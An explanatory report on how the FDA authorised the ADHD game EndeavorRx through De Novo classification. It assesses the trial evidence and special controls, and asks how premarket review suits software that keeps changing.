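# The FDA's De Novo authorisation of EndeavorRx and the premarket review of AI software that keeps changing

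## How the FDA decides whether a new kind of device may be sold

EndeavorRx is a prescription video game for children aged 8 to 12 with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). On 15 June 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, allowed Akili Interactive Labs to market the game as a treatment. The FDA (2020) called it the first game-based therapeutic to receive marketing authorisation for any condition. It is much less clear whether the same kind of review can cover software that later changes because its maker updates it, retrains it on new data or builds it on a model that another company controls.

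The FDA evaluates a device at a point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged in use, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress. The FDA still lists about 1,450 AI-enabled devices that it has authorised, the earliest in 1995. Most of their makers obtained authorisation by comparing their product with one already on sale. Akili had nothing to compare its game with, so it needed a different procedure, called De Novo classification.

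### When software is a medical device

US law defines a device mainly by its purpose. An instrument, machine or similar article is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body. A further clause, quoted in the FDA's *Multiple Function Device Products* (2020), separates devices from drugs by requiring that a device not achieve its main purpose through chemical action in or on the body. A game that treats ADHD therefore falls under the device rules, not the drug rules that cover a pill for the same condition.

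Whether a program is a device therefore depends on its intended use, the medical purpose that the maker claims, and cannot be determined from the code alone. *Meaning of intended uses*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, defines intended use as the "objective intent" of the people responsible for the label. Regulators can infer that intent from labelling, advertising, spoken or written statements, the design of the product or the circumstances of its distribution. The FDA does not regulate a racing game that a studio sells as entertainment, but the same program would be a medical device if the studio sold it as a therapy for inattention in ADHD.

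Intended use can also change after a product goes on sale, even if the product itself stays the same, for instance when a distributor starts to promote it for a new purpose. A company's knowledge that doctors use its authorised device for something else does not by itself create a new intended use. With software, the maker more commonly changes the program and keeps the intended use the same.

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded several kinds of software from the definition of a device: software for hospital administration, electronic patient records, the storage and display of certain data, some tools that support clinicians' decisions, and software for "maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle". The last exclusion applies only if the software's purpose is unrelated to treating or preventing disease. It does not cover an app marketed to improve concentration in children with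 ADHD, though it may well cover one marketed to the general public for the same purpose.

The FDA's *Digital Health Policy Navigator*, an online guide for developers, applies these tests to each function of a product separately, so a product that stores, transfers and analyses data has three functions to assess. Some functions meet the definition of a device but pose so little risk that the FDA chooses not to enforce the requirements.

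### Risk classes and reasonable assurance

Every device belongs to one of three classes. The examples below come from a consumer page of the FDA.

| Class | Requirements | Usual route to market | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I | General controls | Mostly no premarket submission | Tongue depressors, examination gloves |
| II | General and special controls | 510(k) | Dialysis equipment, many catheters |
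| III | General controls and premarket approval | Premarket approval | Mechanical heart valves, implantable infusion pumps |

General controls apply to almost all devices. Makers must register their premises, list their products, follow good manufacturing practice and report harm to the FDA. Special controls are extra requirements that the FDA writes for a specific type of class II device. The FDA's *Regulatory Controls* lists the usual forms as performance standards, patient registries, special labelling, premarket data and surveillance after sale. For EndeavorRx, the agency required clinical testing, software documentation and labelling.

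The U.S. Code's *Classification of devices intended for human use* sorts devices by whether regulators know how to control their risks, though the common labels of low, moderate and high risk are roughly right. A device belongs in class I if general controls are enough, and in class II if they are not but the FDA has sufficient information to write special controls that would be. It belongs in class III if the FDA lacks that information and the device also supports life, is substantially important in preventing impairment of health, or presents a potential unreasonable risk. Putting a device in class II therefore means finding that the FDA understands the risks well enough to set requirements that deal with them. That finding is harder to make about a product that will change, because nobody has seen the later versions.

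"Enough" means enough to provide reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, the standard that runs through all three classes. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Device Classification Procedures* defines its two halves separately:

- There is reasonable assurance that a device is safe when its probable health benefits outweigh its probable risks, given its intended use and adequate directions and warnings. The evidence must also show no unreasonable risk of illness or injury.
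- There is reasonable assurance that a device is effective when it will provide "clinically significant results" in "a significant portion of the target population", again for its intended use and with adequate directions.

The standard does not set a number for either use of "significant", so reviewers must rely heavily on their own judgement. Under the statute, experts must also be able to conclude that the device will have the effect its maker claims, under the conditions on the label. The maker therefore has to prove only what it claims, and Akili claimed only that the game improves attention function "as measured by computer-based testing".

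A maker may submit any evidence, but the FDA relies only on what the regulation calls "valid scientific evidence". For effectiveness, this mainly means well-controlled studies that compare the device with no treatment, a sham device, an established therapy or historical records. The FDA may accept weaker study designs if it finds them sufficient, but it does not accept isolated case reports or unsupported opinion as proof.

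In a well-controlled investigation, the test device must be "standardized in its composition or design and performance", a requirement that matters a great deal for software. The section containing it dates from 1978, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2012). The requirement presumably exists because, if the hundredth patient in a trial uses a materially different product from the first, the average result describes neither product. A program that adjusts its difficulty to each child can arguably still meet the requirement, since the same rule of adjustment applies to every child, but a program that rewrites the rule during the trial is much harder to reconcile with it.

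### 510(k), premarket approval and the class III default

A 510(k), named after a section of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, is a premarket submission in which the maker argues that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. The older device is the predicate. Under the statute the new device must have the same intended use as the predicate, and it must then satisfy one of two conditions:

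- it has the same technological characteristics as the predicate; or
- it has different characteristics, but the data show that it is as safe and effective as a legally marketed device, and it does not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness.

When the technology differs, the FDA may ask only for the minimum information it needs to decide on equivalence.

For premarket approval, the maker has to demonstrate reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness with evidence about its own device, not by comparing it with one already on the market. The FDA's *Recently Approved Devices* describes this review as more rigorous than a 510(k).

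A 510(k) requires a predicate, and a device of a new type has none. Congress provided that any device not on the market before 28 May 1976 goes into class III unless it is substantially equivalent to a suitable older device or the FDA has placed it in a lower class. This happens automatically, without an FDA decision and regardless of the device's actual risk. Without another route, a harmless new device would face the same procedure as a mechanical heart valve.

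### De Novo classification, step by step

Congress created the De Novo process in 1997. The FDA's guidance document *De Novo Classification Process* (2021) gives its purpose as limiting unnecessary expense, for the agency and for industry, on devices for which general and special controls are sufficient. Under the 1997 procedure, a maker had to submit a 510(k) and have the FDA reject it as not substantially equivalent before it could ask the agency to classify the device afresh. In 2012 Congress also allowed a maker that finds no suitable predicate to request De Novo classification directly. Both procedures remain open. A maker whose 510(k) failed only because its performance data were too weak generally cannot use De Novo instead.

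The maker describes the device in its request and recommends a class. If it recommends class II, it must also draft the special controls and explain how they would provide reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. The first company to request authorisation for a new kind of device therefore drafts the rules that its competitors will have to meet, although the FDA decides on the final text.

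The FDA then checks whether the device is new. If it finds a likely predicate, it declines the request and the maker has to file a 510(k). If it finds none, it reviews the evidence against the criteria for classes I and II. It can put the review on hold to ask for more information, and the maker has 180 days to answer.

By law, the FDA must classify the device within 120 days of receiving the request. The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request* gives a goal of 150 review days, excluding any time on hold. The agency received Akili's request on 16 April 2020 and issued its order 60 days later, on 15 June. The 60 days don't include any earlier meetings or submissions.

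The review ends in a written order. If the FDA declines the request, the device stays in class III and the maker may not sell it, but the maker can apply for premarket approval or submit a new request with better data. If the FDA grants the request, the order places the device in class I or II, and the maker may start selling it immediately. The order also creates a new device type with its own entry in the federal regulations. The type created for EndeavorRx covers software that treats ADHD, or one of its symptoms, alongside clinician-supervised care.

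The FDA is supposed to announce a new classification in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, within 30 days of its order. The notice for EndeavorRx, the FDA's *Classification of the Digital Therapy Device for Attention Deficit Hyperactivity Disorder* (2024), came out on 3 September 2024, more than four years late. The delay did not affect the game's legal status, because a classification applies from the date of the order.

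### Cleared, granted, approved

The FDA uses a different verb for each route. It "approves" a premarket approval application, "clears" a device after a 510(k), and "grants" a De Novo request. "Authorised" covers all three. Descriptions of EndeavorRx mixed up these terms from the start. The American Psychiatric Association headlined its report *FDA Approves First Game Based Therapy for ADHD*, and Akili announced an "FDA Clearance". Only the FDA's own release, which used the phrase "permits marketing", worded it accurately. "Approved" is the most misleading term because it suggests that the game went through premarket approval, the process used for heart valves.

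On paper, De Novo has the same standard of proof as premarket approval, despite the difference in verbs. In its guidance on handling uncertainty, the FDA says that both routes require a device's probable benefits to outweigh its probable risks, and the device to give clinically significant results in a significant portion of the target population. The routes differ in the risk of the devices that use them and in what the next company with a similar device must do to sell it.

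### Two senses of precedent

After a De Novo grant, the next company can use the 510(k) route. Under the statute, a device that the FDA has classified this way "shall be a predicate device", which makes EndeavorRx a legal precedent. A competitor with another software treatment for ADHD can compare its product with EndeavorRx, provided that the product also meets the special controls. If a rival's own De Novo request is still pending when the first one succeeds, the FDA declines the rival's request and sends the company to the 510(k) route.

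The legal precedent is narrow, because a new device must have the same intended use as its predicate to be found equivalent. A game for depression could not use EndeavorRx as its predicate, however similar the software. An ADHD program that kept learning from its users after sale would meet that condition, but its technology would differ, so the FDA would have to decide whether continuous learning raises different questions of safety and effectiveness. If it did, EndeavorRx could not be the predicate, and the maker would need its own De Novo grant or premarket approval.

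People also call a decision a precedent when they see it as a model for others to follow. Jeffrey Shuren, then head of the FDA's device centre, used this looser sense when he called EndeavorRx "an important example of the growing field of digital therapy", in a statement that the American Psychiatric Association quoted. An example isn't binding, but it can be useful. The FDA has voluntarily published summaries of its De Novo decisions since 2010, so the maker of that depression game could read the one for EndeavorRx to see what sort of trial the agency accepted. Anyone who proposes that regulators treat other changing software the way the FDA treated EndeavorRx is also relying on the looser sense, because the predicate rule doesn't support that proposal. The strength of the proposal depends on how closely the other software resembles the game, and above all on whether it changes in the same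 way.

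## What EndeavorRx does and what evidence the FDA accepted

Children play EndeavorRx at home on a phone or tablet. A character rides a hoverboard through a fantasy world, past fire and flying objects, according to Xconomy's *Akili Interactive’s Video Game for ADHD Gets the FDA All Clear*. The child tilts the device to steer while tapping targets on the screen. *Enhancing neural markers of attention in children with ADHD*, a study of brain activity in children who played the game, compares the tapping to a go/no-go task, a standard psychological test in which a person must respond to one kind of signal but not another.

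The hard part of the game is steering and tapping at the same time. The software measures how well a child does each task separately and then both together, and the child advances by narrowing the gap between separate and combined performance, according to *Effectiveness of a digital therapeutic as adjunct to treatment with medication*. An algorithm that Akili calls the Selective Stimulus Management Engine keeps adjusting the difficulty so that each child plays close to their limit. It works within performance bounds that Akili set in advance and does not change its own rule for adjusting the difficulty.

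A day's treatment is five "missions" of four to five minutes each, or about 25 minutes in all. Children play five days a week for four weeks. The game locks after the day's allotted play, which caps the dose. It also sends reminders to children and parents.

Akili's chief executive, Eddie Martucci, told Xconomy in *First Video Game Therapy Heads to FDA* (2017) that the software was meant to activate brain networks involved in attention and impulse control, but that the company was still working out how repeated activation improves brain function. The legal standard concerns results rather than mechanisms, so the case for the game rested on what happened to the children who played it.

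### From a 2013 study to the order of June 2020

The research behind EndeavorRx came from the University of California, San Francisco, where the neuroscientist Adam Gazzaley worked on it before becoming Akili's chief science adviser. The FDA's decision summary, hosted by Innolitics (2020), cites a 2013 *Nature* paper by J.A. Anguera and colleagues as the scientific origin of EndeavorRx. That paper studied video game training in older adults, so Akili still had to show that the approach worked in children with ADHD. It ran a small proof-of-concept study and then a large randomised trial called STARS-ADHD, which enrolled children between July 2016 and November 2017.

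The whole process took much longer than the 60 days between Akili's De Novo request and the FDA's order, because Akili had already applied once. PureTech Health (2019), which created Akili, told shareholders that Akili had filed an application for the game in 2018. KFF Health News' *A Prescription For Video Games?*, summarising a report by the news site STAT, dated the filing to mid-2018 and noted that the FDA had still not decided a year and a half later. Akili would not say whether the agency had asked for changes or a new study. On 9 April 2020, PureTech told investors that the FDA had still not granted clearance, in a statement reproduced in DirectorsTalk's *PureTech Health No material delays in ongoing work or anticipated milestones* (2020). The FDA received the successful request one week later.

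None of these accounts explains what became of the 2018 application. The database entry for the 2020 request lists it as "direct", which means that it did not follow a rejected 510(k). So the first application may well have been an earlier De Novo request that Akili withdrew or the FDA declined, but this is a guess. Akili certainly had more evidence by the second attempt. PureTech Health's *PureTech Affiliate Akili Announces New AKL-T01 Study Achieved Primary Endpoint* (2020) announced the results of a further study, STARS-Adjunct, in January 2020, too late for the 2018 filing. (AKL-T01 was the game's name during development.)

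Some families got the game before the FDA had finished its review. *First video game-based treatment gets go ahead from FDA* (Mezher, 2020) reported that the FDA temporarily relaxed its rules for digital psychiatric devices in April 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic, and that Akili used the policy to release the game without a prescription. The order of 15 June then allowed Akili to market it as a prescription device.

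### The STARS-ADHD trial

Akili relied mainly on its pivotal trial, STARS-ADHD. The trial's primary outcome was a score on the Test of Variables of Attention (TOVA), a computer test that the FDA had already cleared as an aid to assessing attention. A child watches a screen, responds to targets and holds back when anything else appears. Targets are rare in one phase and frequent in the other. According to *Integrating single-channel EEG neurofeedback into video game-based digital therapeutics for ADHD*, the software then combines vigilance, impulsivity and processing speed into one figure, the Attention Performance Index. Higher scores are better, and children with attention problems typically score below zero.

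The investigators evaluated 857 children aged 8 to 12 at 20 American sites and excluded 509. Of those excluded, 482 did not meet the inclusion criteria, mostly because they had not scored below −1.8 on the TOVA. Many children with ADHD evidently score too well on this test to qualify, so the results apply only to those who score below the cutoff. The trial also excluded children with other significant psychiatric diagnoses and required participants to be off ADHD medication.

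The investigators randomly assigned 180 of the remaining 348 children to EndeavorRx and 168 to a control, an educational word game also designed by Akili. The control offered similar rewards but used different stimuli and lacked the adaptive algorithm. Staff told families that the study was testing two different treatments, so that both groups would think they might be getting a real one. Both groups were told to play for the same amount of time each day for four weeks.

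Kollins, DeLoss, Cañadas and colleagues published the results in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2020, under the title *A novel digital intervention for actively reducing severity of paediatric ADHD (STARS-ADHD)*. Akili paid for the trial. TOVA scores rose by an average of 0.93 points in the EndeavorRx group and 0.03 in the control group (p = 0.006). The non-parametric estimate of the median effect was 0.88 points (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 1.49).

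That is solid evidence of an effect on the test, but the effect is small. Individual changes had a standard deviation of about 3.15 points in each group, so the difference between the groups is a little under 0.3 standard deviations. If the changes were roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen child from the EndeavorRx group would have improved more than a randomly chosen control child about 58% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. The control group started at an average of −4.94. Assuming randomisation gave the EndeavorRx group a similar start, its average was still around −4 after treatment, well below the −1.8 cut-off.

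The proportion of children who improved may be easier to interpret. Muoio, in *Full publication of pivotal trial data outlines Akili's case for FDA regulation*, reported these figures from the published paper:

| Outcome | EndeavorRx | Word game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TOVA score rose by the preset amount | 47% | 32% |
| Reached the normal range on at least one objective measure of attention | 36% | 21% |

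On either outcome, about one extra child in seven benefited from playing EndeavorRx instead of the word game.

Catalá-López and Hutton, who had no part in the trial, reviewed it in the same issue of the journal, in *Digital health interventions for children with ADHD* (2020). They praised its size, randomisation and blinding, but noted that four weeks is short and that the main analysis left out some children after randomisation because their tests were invalid or missing. The omissions look modest, at least in the control group, where the average change is based on 160 of 168 children. Of all participants, 97% completed the study.

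Side effects were mild. Twelve of the 180 children who played EndeavorRx (6.7%) had adverse events that investigators linked to treatment, compared with three of the 168 controls. The most common were frustration (five children), headache (three) and emotional reactions (two). None of the events was serious, and no child stopped treatment because of them.

### What parents and clinicians saw

The investigators also collected ratings of the children's behaviour from parents and clinicians on seven scales: three scores from the ADHD Rating Scale (total, inattention and hyperactivity), the Impairment Rating Scale, a clinician's judgement of overall improvement, and two parental ratings of working memory and self-control. In its summary of the trial, the FDA reported "no statistically meaningful difference" between the groups on these scales. Catalá-López and Hutton noted that the trial found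 no effect on any prespecified secondary outcome, which also included a computer test of working memory.

This result is easy to miss. Innolitics writes, in a short abstract above the FDA's document, that the secondary endpoints "also favored EndeavorRx". In the document, the FDA wrote only that three of five clinical outcomes "numerically favored" the game, which is compatible with chance. But the FDA was less precise in its conclusion, where it cited improvements in symptoms and impairment that favoured EndeavorRx over control.

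Children in both groups improved on these scales. Anil Jina, Akili's chief medical officer, suggested to Muoio that the word game had been too convincing a placebo, because families had expected more from it than from EndeavorRx. This is plausible, and it makes the TOVA result more credible, since higher expectations of the word game should have helped the control group. Jina also pointed to the share of children whose ratings improved by a meaningful amount, which was higher with EndeavorRx on the Impairment Rating Scale (p = 0.05). But with so many secondary comparisons, one borderline result is weak evidence. The FDA blacked out most of the response rates in its public summary, so readers cannot check the size of the differences there.

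### The other four studies

STARS-Adjunct was meant to show effects on daily life. It enrolled 206 children aged 8 to 14. Of these, 130 were taking stimulants that did not adequately control their ADHD, and 76 were taking no ADHD medication. All played EndeavorRx for a month, stopped for a month and then played for another month. The study had no randomised control group, and the families knew what treatment they were getting.

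The primary outcome was the Impairment Rating Scale, which covers areas such as schoolwork, social life and self-esteem. After the first month, the average score improved by 0.7 points in the children on stimulants and 0.5 in the others (p < 0.001 for both). The gains held through the pause and grew in the second month of play. According to Xconomy, about half of families reported a meaningful change in their child's daily impairment after one month and 68% after two. Those figures must come from STARS-Adjunct, because it was the only one of the five studies with a second month of treatment.

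These gains are hard to attribute to EndeavorRx. In STARS-ADHD, children who played the word game improved about as much on the same scale as those who played EndeavorRx, and there is no obvious reason to think the improvement in STARS-Adjunct was different. The FDA treated the stable scores during the pause as a sign that benefits last, but one would also expect stable scores if EndeavorRx had not caused the improvement. The further gain in the second month is better evidence of an effect, although parents who knew that treatment had resumed may have been looking for improvement.

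STARS-Adjunct also supplied the FDA's evidence on schoolwork. Scores on short reading and maths tests rose significantly among the 71 children whose TOVA score had improved by at least 0.9 points, but not among the other 129. This suggests that the TOVA measures something relevant to school, but it does not establish that the game improved schoolwork. A child who was better rested or more motivated on the second test day would probably do better on all of the tests.

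The remaining three studies were small:

- In the proof-of-concept study, 40 children with ADHD and 40 without it all played EndeavorRx for four weeks. TOVA scores rose by 1.43 points in the first group (p = 0.03) and by a non-significant 0.39 in the second.
- A pilot in 19 children with both autism and ADHD was randomised and blinded. The 11 who played EndeavorRx gained 1.86 points on the TOVA (p = 0.12) and the eight controls lost 0.82.
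- A pilot in children with sensory processing disorder gave the game to 20 who also had ADHD, 13 who did not, and 24 healthy children. All three groups improved on two TOVA measures of reaction time, but parents reported less inattention only in the group with ADHD.

The FDA counted over 600 children with ADHD across the five studies. About 176 of them were in control groups, so roughly 457 played the game.

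### Is a better TOVA score a benefit?

Akili chose the TOVA because it is objective. "You can't really lie on it or cheat on it," Jina told Muoio. Hope can bias a parent's rating of how a child behaved last week, but it has much less influence on how fast and accurately the child responds to a target.

The control group further strengthens the result. Control children also took the test twice, spent weeks playing a game on a tablet and believed that it might help them. Practice at the test, the passage of time and placebo effects should therefore have raised their scores too. Their scores hardly changed, so something specific to EndeavorRx very probably caused the difference.

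Comparison with the control game cannot establish how general the improvement was. EndeavorRx drills children in tapping targets quickly and ignoring distractors, and the TOVA measures how well they respond to targets and ignore everything else. The word game trained neither skill. Children may therefore have become more attentive in general, or only better at a particular kind of screen task. Outcomes that don't resemble the game would help distinguish these possibilities. STARS-ADHD included behaviour ratings and a working memory test, and neither showed a difference. This suggests a narrow effect, although four weeks may be too short for a change in attention to show up in behaviour.

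Michelle Colder Carras, a public health researcher with no ties to Akili, asked in PsychiatryOnline whether playing the game would change how children get on at home and with their friends. She welcomed the authorisation as groundbreaking, but cautioned that the FDA's benchmarks for marketing a product differ from what doctors and parents might consider clinically important.

The 2024 review *Improving the efficacy and effectiveness of evidence-based psychosocial interventions for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder* calls digital therapeutics the most controversial non-drug treatment for ADHD. Some consensus statements have declared them effective and others ineffective, and there is a perceived gap between the FDA's benchmarks and those of the professional bodies that evaluate psychosocial treatments.

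*Digital Mental Health*, a 2026 review of FDA-authorised products, is more favourable. It cites a meta-analysis of 14 randomised trials with 1,183 participants in which game-based treatments, including EndeavorRx, reduced inattention and hyperactivity as rated by parents and teachers. Medication worked better, and the review lists limited transfer to real life as a weakness. The pooled result is hard to apply to EndeavorRx, because its pivotal trial found no difference on such ratings. The 2024 review argues that such averages can't be interpreted anyway, because the games train different abilities by different methods.

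Developers have continued to use the TOVA regardless. Patient Care Online (2025) reported that it was the primary endpoint in a sham-controlled trial that tested another company's game in more than 500 adults.

### Why it matters that the children started with low scores

Any test score reflects both a child's usual ability and the luck of the day. If investigators admit only children who score below a cut-off, they will admit some who were merely having a bad day, and those children will tend to do better next time without any treatment. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. As a rough rule, the expected rise is

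(1 − *r*) × (*m* − *s*),

where *r* is the correlation between a first and second test, *m* is the average of the population from which the children come, and *s* is the average of the children selected. Suppose, purely for illustration, that children with ADHD average −2, the selected children average −5 and the correlation is 0.8. The selected group would then gain 0.6 points on a second test with no treatment at all, about two thirds of the gain that EndeavorRx produced in STARS-ADHD.

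A randomised control group solves the problem, because regression affects both groups equally. Without one, nobody can separate the effect of the treatment from the effect of selection. The average changes in TOVA score show why this matters:

| Study and group | Children | Randomised control? | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| STARS-ADHD, EndeavorRx | 180 | Yes | +0.93 |
| STARS-ADHD, word game | 168 | Yes | +0.03 |
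| Proof of concept, all with ADHD | 40 | No | +1.43 |
| Proof of concept, lower-scoring subgroup with ADHD | 22 | No | +3.05 |
| Similar game in China | 95 | No | +2.45 |

The subgroup figure comes from *Proof-of-concept study of an at-home, engaging, digital intervention for pediatric ADHD*. The Chinese figure comes from *Efficacy and Safety of a Video Game–Like Digital Therapy Intervention*, a 2026 study whose investigators took its data as evidence that their game works. Both uncontrolled studies found larger gains than the randomised trial, and in the proof-of-concept study the lower-scoring children gained most. Regression to the mean would produce that pattern, but so would a treatment that helps most the children with the most room to improve.

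Akili can reasonably reply that placebo groups do not improve on the TOVA. Stamatis, Farlow and colleagues (2024) made this argument in the *Supplementary Materials* to *Two single arm trials of AKL-T01, a digital therapeutic*, to defend later trials that had no control group. Teenagers gained 2.6 points in those trials and adults gained 6.5. The STARS-ADHD controls, who were also selected for low scores, changed by 0.03 points, and control groups in two smaller trials of Akili's games got worse. Placebo effects in other companies' trials in children and teenagers were also small.

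This is fairly persuasive for children, and it suggests that regression was weaker in practice than in the example above. It is less persuasive for adults. The same document cites a drug trial in which 60 adults on placebo improved by 3.0 points in six weeks, more than three times the improvement with EndeavorRx in STARS-ADHD. Stamatis and colleagues showed that their adult result still exceeded that figure, but a placebo group from another trial is a weaker comparison than a control group within the same trial.

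### How the FDA weighed benefit and risk

Across all the studies, 34.5% of treated participants moved into the normal range on at least one objective measure of attention. The FDA used this as its main figure for the game's benefit and called it "a clinically meaningful improvement in attention".

The figure is less impressive than it sounds. A child who reached the normal range on one measure could still be well outside it on others, and using more measures makes it more likely that a child will reach the normal range on one of them by chance. The pooled figure also has no comparison group. In STARS-ADHD, the one large trial with one, 21% of the children who played the word game reached the same goal.

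The FDA reported that 50 of 538 participants (9.3%) had adverse events related to treatment: 12 in STARS-ADHD, 37 in STARS-Adjunct and one in the autism pilot. The 538 include about 81 children without ADHD, none of whom had a related event, and excluding them raises the rate to about 11%. In STARS-Adjunct, where children played for two months, the rate was 18%, and most of the events were frustration. The events were mild or moderate, only three children stopped treatment because of them, and no participant reported lasting harm. The FDA also said that testing and labelling would have to address the risks of seizures, screen addiction, poorer sleep, and symptoms worsening if the treatment did not work.

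The FDA also considered what families wanted. In one market research study, about 90% of caregivers of children who were taking or had taken ADHD medication said they would ask their doctor for a digital treatment with EndeavorRx's profile. This suggests demand for an alternative to drugs but does not measure the treatment's benefit.

The FDA's decision is easier to defend than the 34.5% figure alone suggests. A small benefit can outweigh even smaller risks, and the FDA authorised the game only to improve attention on computer tests, not to treat ADHD as a whole. The authorisation covers children with a demonstrated attention problem, who are to use the game as one part of a programme that may include medication, therapy or educational support. The indication also includes a warning that patients "may not display benefits in typical behavioral symptoms, such as hyperactivity". This wording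 is somewhat generous to Akili, because hyperactivity is the only symptom named, but the scales on which STARS-ADHD found no difference also included ratings of inattention, the problem the game is supposed to treat.

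## What the FDA required of the maker, and what later products inherited

The FDA accepted that the game's small benefit outweighed its risks, provided that Akili met a set of special controls. These controls are now in section 882.5803 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

### The special controls and the risks behind them

In its classification order, the FDA listed six groups of risks and the kinds of control that should reduce each one:

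| Risk | Clinical testing | Software checks | Labelling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treatment does not work, and symptoms worsen or go uncontrolled | Yes | No | Yes |
| Software fails and delays access to treatment | No | Yes | Yes |
| Frustration, emotional reaction, dizziness, nausea, headache, eye strain or joint pain | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seizure | Yes | No | Yes |
| Screen addiction | Yes | No | Yes |
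| Poorer sleep | Yes | No | Yes |

The maker must test the product on patients under the conditions stated on the label, evaluate its effect with "a validated measure" and record all adverse events. The regulation does not name the TOVA or require a control group, a minimum length of treatment or a minimum size of effect. Akili had supplied a large randomised trial, but the FDA did not require that design in the rule.

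Capturing adverse events is a good way to detect frustration and headaches, which are fairly common and appear within weeks, but a poor way to detect rare harms such as seizures. If a harm affects a fraction *p* of users, the chance of seeing no case among *n* participants is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops below 5% once *p* exceeds roughly 3/*n*. None of the 538 participants who played EndeavorRx before its authorisation had a serious adverse event, so the data rule out (with 95% confidence) only serious adverse event rates above about one in 180. STARS-ADHD also excluded children with a history of seizures not caused by fever, according to a comparison of trials that the FDA (2023) published later.

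A trial of one or two months may end before addiction or poor sleep develops. The FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *EndeavorRx*, describes no specific test for either, but it cites published research on video game addiction and on night-time media use among teenagers with ADHD.

Under the software requirement, the maker must describe all the features and functions that deliver the therapy, which for EndeavorRx would include the rule that adjusts the difficulty. It must also submit verification that the program meets its specification, validation that the finished product suits its users and purpose, and a hazard analysis of how the product could cause harm and what would prevent it.

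The labelling must contain five items:

- instructions for use, with images that show how to interact with the device;
- the minimum operating system that the software needs;
- a warning that the device is not a standalone treatment;
- a warning that it does not replace the patient's medication;
- for physicians only, a summary of the clinical testing.

The two warnings address the risk of ineffective treatment, because a child whose parents replace medication with the game could get worse. The operating system requirement should prevent some failures of access. But none of the five items mentions seizures, addiction or sleep, although the FDA relies on labelling to reduce all three risks. On its own label, Akili tells parents to stop the treatment and contact the child's healthcare provider if a seizure occurs, and cautions that the game may not suit children with photosensitive epilepsy.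 A competitor would probably have to include something similar to satisfy a reviewer, but section 882.5803 does not explicitly require it.

### Level of concern, prescription and general controls

The FDA also graded the software's "level of concern", under guidance from 2005. The grade depends on how badly a failure could hurt someone if the maker took no steps to reduce the risk. The FDA graded EndeavorRx "moderate" because a failure might cause a minor injury, according to the agency's reasoning as reproduced by Innolitics. The grade covers only malfunctions, so it does not measure whether the game helps a child when it works properly.

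The FDA restricted EndeavorRx to prescription use. Anyone can download the app, but a family needs a prescription to get the code that activates the treatment. The restriction applies to Akili's product under a general regulation for prescription devices and is not one of the special controls. This later made it easier for Akili to sell a version without a prescription.

The general controls also applied, including the rules on good manufacturing practice, which govern changes. In its 2023 letter to Akili, the FDA pointed out that a maker must review, approve and document every change to a device's design, whether or not it needs a new submission. So Akili could not lawfully alter the game without keeping a record, but the FDA would not necessarily see that record before families received the new version.

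### Nothing about later versions

Special controls can include patient registries and postmarket surveillance, but the FDA used neither for this device type. Neither Section 882.5803 nor the FDA's decision summary for EndeavorRx requires a plan for updates, continuing measurement of performance or a postmarket study.

The agency therefore depends mainly on adverse event reports to learn how the game performs in use. These reports can reveal injuries, but they detect lost benefit poorly. If an update made EndeavorRx less effective, some children who would have improved would no longer do so. But more than half of the treated children in STARS-ADHD did not reach the preset improvement anyway, so a parent could not tell that the update was to blame and would have little reason to report the lack of improvement.

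This omission was reasonable in 2020 for a low-risk game that adapted by a fixed rule. It would be harder to defend for software whose treatment changes from one version to the next, but the special controls don't distinguish between the two kinds of software.

Akili's observational study of 198 users of its later adult product runs from October 2023 to December 2026, according to BiotechHunter's *EndeavorOTC™ Prospective Product Registry*. The study began eight months before the FDA cleared that product, so it is unlikely to have been a condition of the clearance.

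### Three products that used EndeavorRx as a predicate

By May 2026, the FDA had cleared three products after EndeavorRx through the 510(k) route, none of them in 2026, according to RegDataLab's *QFT — Digital Therapeutic Software For Attention Deficit Hyperactivity Disorder Class II*. Akili made two, and Lumos Labs, which makes the Lumosity brain-training games, made the third, Prismira.

| | EndeavorRx 3.0 | EndeavorOTC | Prismira |
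| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cleared | 13 December 2023 | 14 June 2024 | 13 June 2025 |
| Ages | 8–17 | 18 and over | 22–55 |
| Access | Prescription | Over the counter | Prescription |
| New trial | 162 teenagers, no control group | 221 adults, no control group | 560 adults, randomised against a sham |
| Length of treatment | 4 weeks | 6 weeks | 9 weeks |
| Participants in main analysis | 146 | 153 | 456 |
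| Average TOVA change | +2.64 | +6.46 | +1.09 (sham +0.30) |

All three named the original 2020 game as their predicate. The companies wrote the public summaries of these clearances, so the summaries contain the companies' arguments, which the FDA found sufficient.

To use the predicate, each company had to show that its product had the same intended use. The summaries define that use very broadly, to cover adaptive software that responds to how a patient performs and that treats psychiatric disorders or cognitive problems linked to a medical condition. Under this definition, a change from children to adults alters the indications for use, meaning the patients and condition named on the label, but not the intended use. Read literally, the definition would also cover a game for depression, but the device type is limited to ADHD.

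### EndeavorRx 3.0: older children

The main change in version 3.0 was the age range, which Akili extended from 8–12 to 8–17. The company also released the game on Android and made small changes to improve accessibility and keep players engaged, but it did not change the core therapeutic software.

For the younger children, Akili relied on trials it had already submitted, but it ran a new study of teenagers at 14 American sites. The teenagers followed the same four-week programme but could stay on a stable dose of medication. Their average TOVA score rose from −5.45 to −2.81. About a quarter finished above zero, compared with 11% of the younger children who had played the game in STARS-ADHD. Four of the 162 teenagers had side effects attributed to the game; three experienced frustration and one had a headache.

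Akili justified the lack of a control group by arguing that placebo groups barely improve on the TOVA, that STARS-ADHD had already shown that the game worked better than another game, and that the device was low-risk. The summary published by the FDA calls the TOVA "not susceptible to placebo effect" in people with ADHD, but also warns that a placebo effect may have inflated the results. It adds that the study could still have detected a benefit over a control group that improved by up to 1.7 points.

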